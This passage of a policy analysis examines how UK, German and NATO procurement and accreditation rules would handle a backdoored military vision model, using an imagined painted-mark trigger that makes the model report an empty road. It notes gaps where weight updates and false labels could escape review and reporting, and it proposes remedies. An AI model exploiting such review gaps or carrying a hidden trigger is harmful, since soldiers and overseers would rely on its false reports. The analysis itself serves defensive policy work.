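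Officials still lack good methods for some of this work. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It said it could not yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning changes to the design of the system around the AI. For example, a conventional program could stop an AI pilot from descending below a set height. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but have not necessarily addressed how AI differs from other technology. It recommends contracts designed for AI and a larger market of trusted assessors.

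The supplier rules are older and more detailed. Under the UK MOD's *Cyber Security Model*, contracts require suppliers to meet the controls in a defence standard, and suppliers assess themselves with a questionnaire. Cyber Exchange's *New defence Cyber Security Model announced* lists four risk levels, from 0 to 3. A supplier that subcontracts must assess the risk again, and the subcontractor completes its own questionnaire. An annotation firm working on the vehicle-marking tool could therefore have its own duties. A supplier that falls short can submit an improvement plan with dates or explain why it cannot comply.

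Since 2025, suppliers have also been able to get Defence Cyber Certification, an outside assessment. A certificate lasts three years, with a yearly confirmation, and was not yet mandatory according to *Navigating MOD Cyber Compliance*, a page by Logiq, a company that advises suppliers. In March 2026 the UK MOD confirmed in *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026) that it would accept a certificate as evidence that a supplier meets the controls. Defence Digital's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) reports that all industry partners have been asked to reach Level 0, the lowest, by 31 December 2026. Like its American counterpart, the certificate covers the company's security and cannot show that a model is uncompromised.

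### What NATO requires of suppliers

The main public rules are in NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024) (CIS means communication and information systems). The directive binds NATO bodies, member countries and outside organisations that own, run or support systems handling NATO classified information. It does not cover purely national systems that never handle such information.

Providers must keep up-to-date bills of materials for each covered system's software, firmware and hardware. The directive does not require a similar list for models or training data. It does require a national authority to approve certain security products, including encryption equipment, operating systems and firewalls. A vision model is not one of these products, so it does not need its own approval, but an authority would have to accredit the system that contains it.

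Before NATO bodies choose a supplier for NATO's own systems, they must assess how it secures its supply chain, how it would change a product after somebody finds a vulnerability, and how it would respond to a breach. They may accept compliance with an international standard as evidence, case by case. These questions also apply to AI companies, but an AI company could answer them well without saying who labelled its data.

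An older document from NATO (2017) sets supply-chain requirements for makers of security products. The vendor signs a statement about its own practices and asks its direct suppliers for an assessment of theirs. The document recommends separating duties so that no single employee can easily tamper with a product. That advice would also suit annotation firms. But the document was written for physical goods as much as software, and much of it concerns warehouses, scrap and tamper-proof seals.

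NATO may have requirements for AI that are not public. Mykolas Romeris University (2026) describes three classified or restricted documents as the backbone of NATO's accreditation framework, and these could contain such requirements. NATO could also have put its own terms into the contract for Maven.

### Who approves a connection

Before a system may handle NATO classified information, an authority has to accredit it, which means deciding that its protection is adequate and the remaining risk acceptable. National authorities accredit national systems, and NATO authorities accredit NATO systems. When two systems fall under different authorities, NATO requires both authorities to approve any connection between them. They review the type of connection, the data that will cross it, the security measures and the test results. Each system must treat the other as untrusted.

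Accreditation can be divided even within one country. In Bulgaria, one agency accredits national systems that handle NATO information and another, DKSI, accredits their links to NATO systems, according to DKSI's instructions (2021). The *Accreditation Strategy* (2009), written for joint arms projects among a group of European countries, similarly let each country keep accrediting its own systems but required a separate security statement for connections between them.

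Allies therefore accept each other's assessments only in part. A country that approves a connection relies on its partner's authority to have accredited everything on the other side, rather than repeating that work. For security products such as firewalls, the directive calls for approval by "a" national authority, which suggests that one member can rely on another's approval. It also favours the Common Criteria, an international method of evaluating security products. But it does not appear to require any member to accept another's assessment of an AI model.

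### One model, two countries and a NATO network

Suppose a British company makes the vehicle-marking model and Britain's Ministry of Defence approves it. A German integrator then builds the model into a drone-video product made only for the Bundeswehr. Germany connects the product to a NATO network that carries classified information.

| Step | Who examines it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Britain adopts the model | Ministry of Defence | Evidence about the AI system, including the origin of its data, and the supplier's security |
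| Germany buys the product | Procurement office, and for selected software a military test centre | Whether the product meets the contract |
| Germany uses it with NATO information | German accreditation authority | The security of the whole system and the remaining risk |
| Germany connects it to the NATO network | German and NATO accreditation authorities | The connection, the data crossing it, the security measures and the test results |

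Only the British rules clearly call for evidence of where the data came from. That evidence reaches Germany only if the ministry or the company passes it on, and parts of it may be secret. The Germans could test the product themselves but would be unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor.

Updates are another weak point. NATO's directive requires the operator to assess how each change affects security and whether the accreditation authority needs to be involved. An operator could reasonably decide that new weights do not need a new review if the program and its connections stay the same. The June update might then go into use without any of these authorities reviewing it.

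Suppose that British soldiers discover the painted-mark backdoor in August. The Ministry of Defence learns of it and presumably tells the company. According to the UK MOD's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)*, British suppliers must report security incidents affecting classified defence material, but false labels on unclassified pictures might not count as such incidents.

The German integrator can be sure of a warning only if its contract with the British company requires one, and the Bundeswehr can be sure of one only if its contract with the integrator does. Britain could also warn Germany directly or through the NATO groups in which the Bundeswehr exchanges information about vulnerabilities. Once the Bundeswehr knows, its security officer must tell the German accreditation authority.

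Incidents affecting NATO's own systems must be reported to its chief information officer and cybersecurity centre. But they might not recognise a false report of an empty road as a security incident if it arrived from Germany in the correct format.

When NATO's auditors find a weakness in a system outside NATO's own organisation, they may report it only to the body affected and its security authority. This keeps a member's weaknesses from circulating among the 31 others, but another ally that uses the same AI model in a different product may well not learn of the weakness.

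Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This product is exempt because it is made only for the Bundeswehr. If the company also sold a civilian version with the same backdoor, civilian officials might learn of the backdoor before the German army did.

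### Four ways to close the gap

Common minimum requirements would give each ally the same basic rights against a supplier. They could require suppliers to list models and data sets, keep records of label changes and warn every military customer about a serious flaw. Paulus expects suppliers to be more willing to meet requirements that several countries share. CEPA wants NATO to promote compulsory standards for digital products and suggests excluding countries from joint purchases if they ignore agreed standards.

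Governments may object that this lets an alliance decide what they can buy, and excluding a country from joint purchases could leave it with worse equipment. New standards also take about two years to agree. Small firms and volunteer projects might give up defence work if the rules are too demanding, so Paulus recommends considering easier terms for them. Requiring only record-keeping and warnings would cost much less than full certification.

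Under mutual recognition, Germany would accept Britain's approval instead of repeating the assessment. This would save money and help small allies that have few AI specialists. But an approval applies to a particular use, and a model good enough for sorting old video may not be good enough for choosing targets. Companies might also take their products to the country with the least strict assessors, and any mistake those assessors made would affect every ally.

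Fewer assessments also mean fewer chances to find a backdoor. Suppose each country's assessors have a 10 percent chance of finding one. If all 32 members tested separately, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 97 percent (1 − 0.9^32), compared with 10 percent for a single shared assessment. The real gain would be smaller, because assessors who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. The other allies would also benefit only if the country that found the backdoor told them. A reasonable compromise is for allies to share evidence and test results while each decides for itself whether to use the system.

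Joint testing would let allies pool specialists, computers and pictures. CEPA suggests that NATO's military commands test compliance with standards during exercises. ECFR proposes a multinational certification authority that would also let participating governments inspect the source code. The main objection is secrecy, because good test pictures can reveal what a country's sensors see and the results can reveal what its weapons miss. Joint testing would also need funding for staff, who are already scarce, and a supplier's home government may refuse to share the code. ECFR accepts that a separate European architecture would be expensive if Washington refused, but thinks that dependence could cost more.

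Shared incident reporting requires governments to give up the least control. Each ally could still choose its own products and decide how to respond to a warning. Governments will worry that a warning could leak and show an enemy where to attack, or reveal that they have discovered an enemy's operation. An alert could reduce this danger by giving only the component, the affected versions and a temporary remedy, without saying which forces use the component. Some delay may be justified while a government protects a source, but the reporting agreement should limit it, since soldiers elsewhere may be relying on the faulty model.

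Most of the work would fall on the countries receiving the alerts, because each would have to know whether it had the component. Paulus advises against one central register of the Bundeswehr's software, since an intruder could steal it, and prefers separate inventories in a common format. Allies could do the same and search their own lists when an alert arrived. In the imagined case, Britain could share the model's name and version in August. Germany could then stop using the model the same day, but only if the integrator had told the Bundeswehr which model was inside its product.
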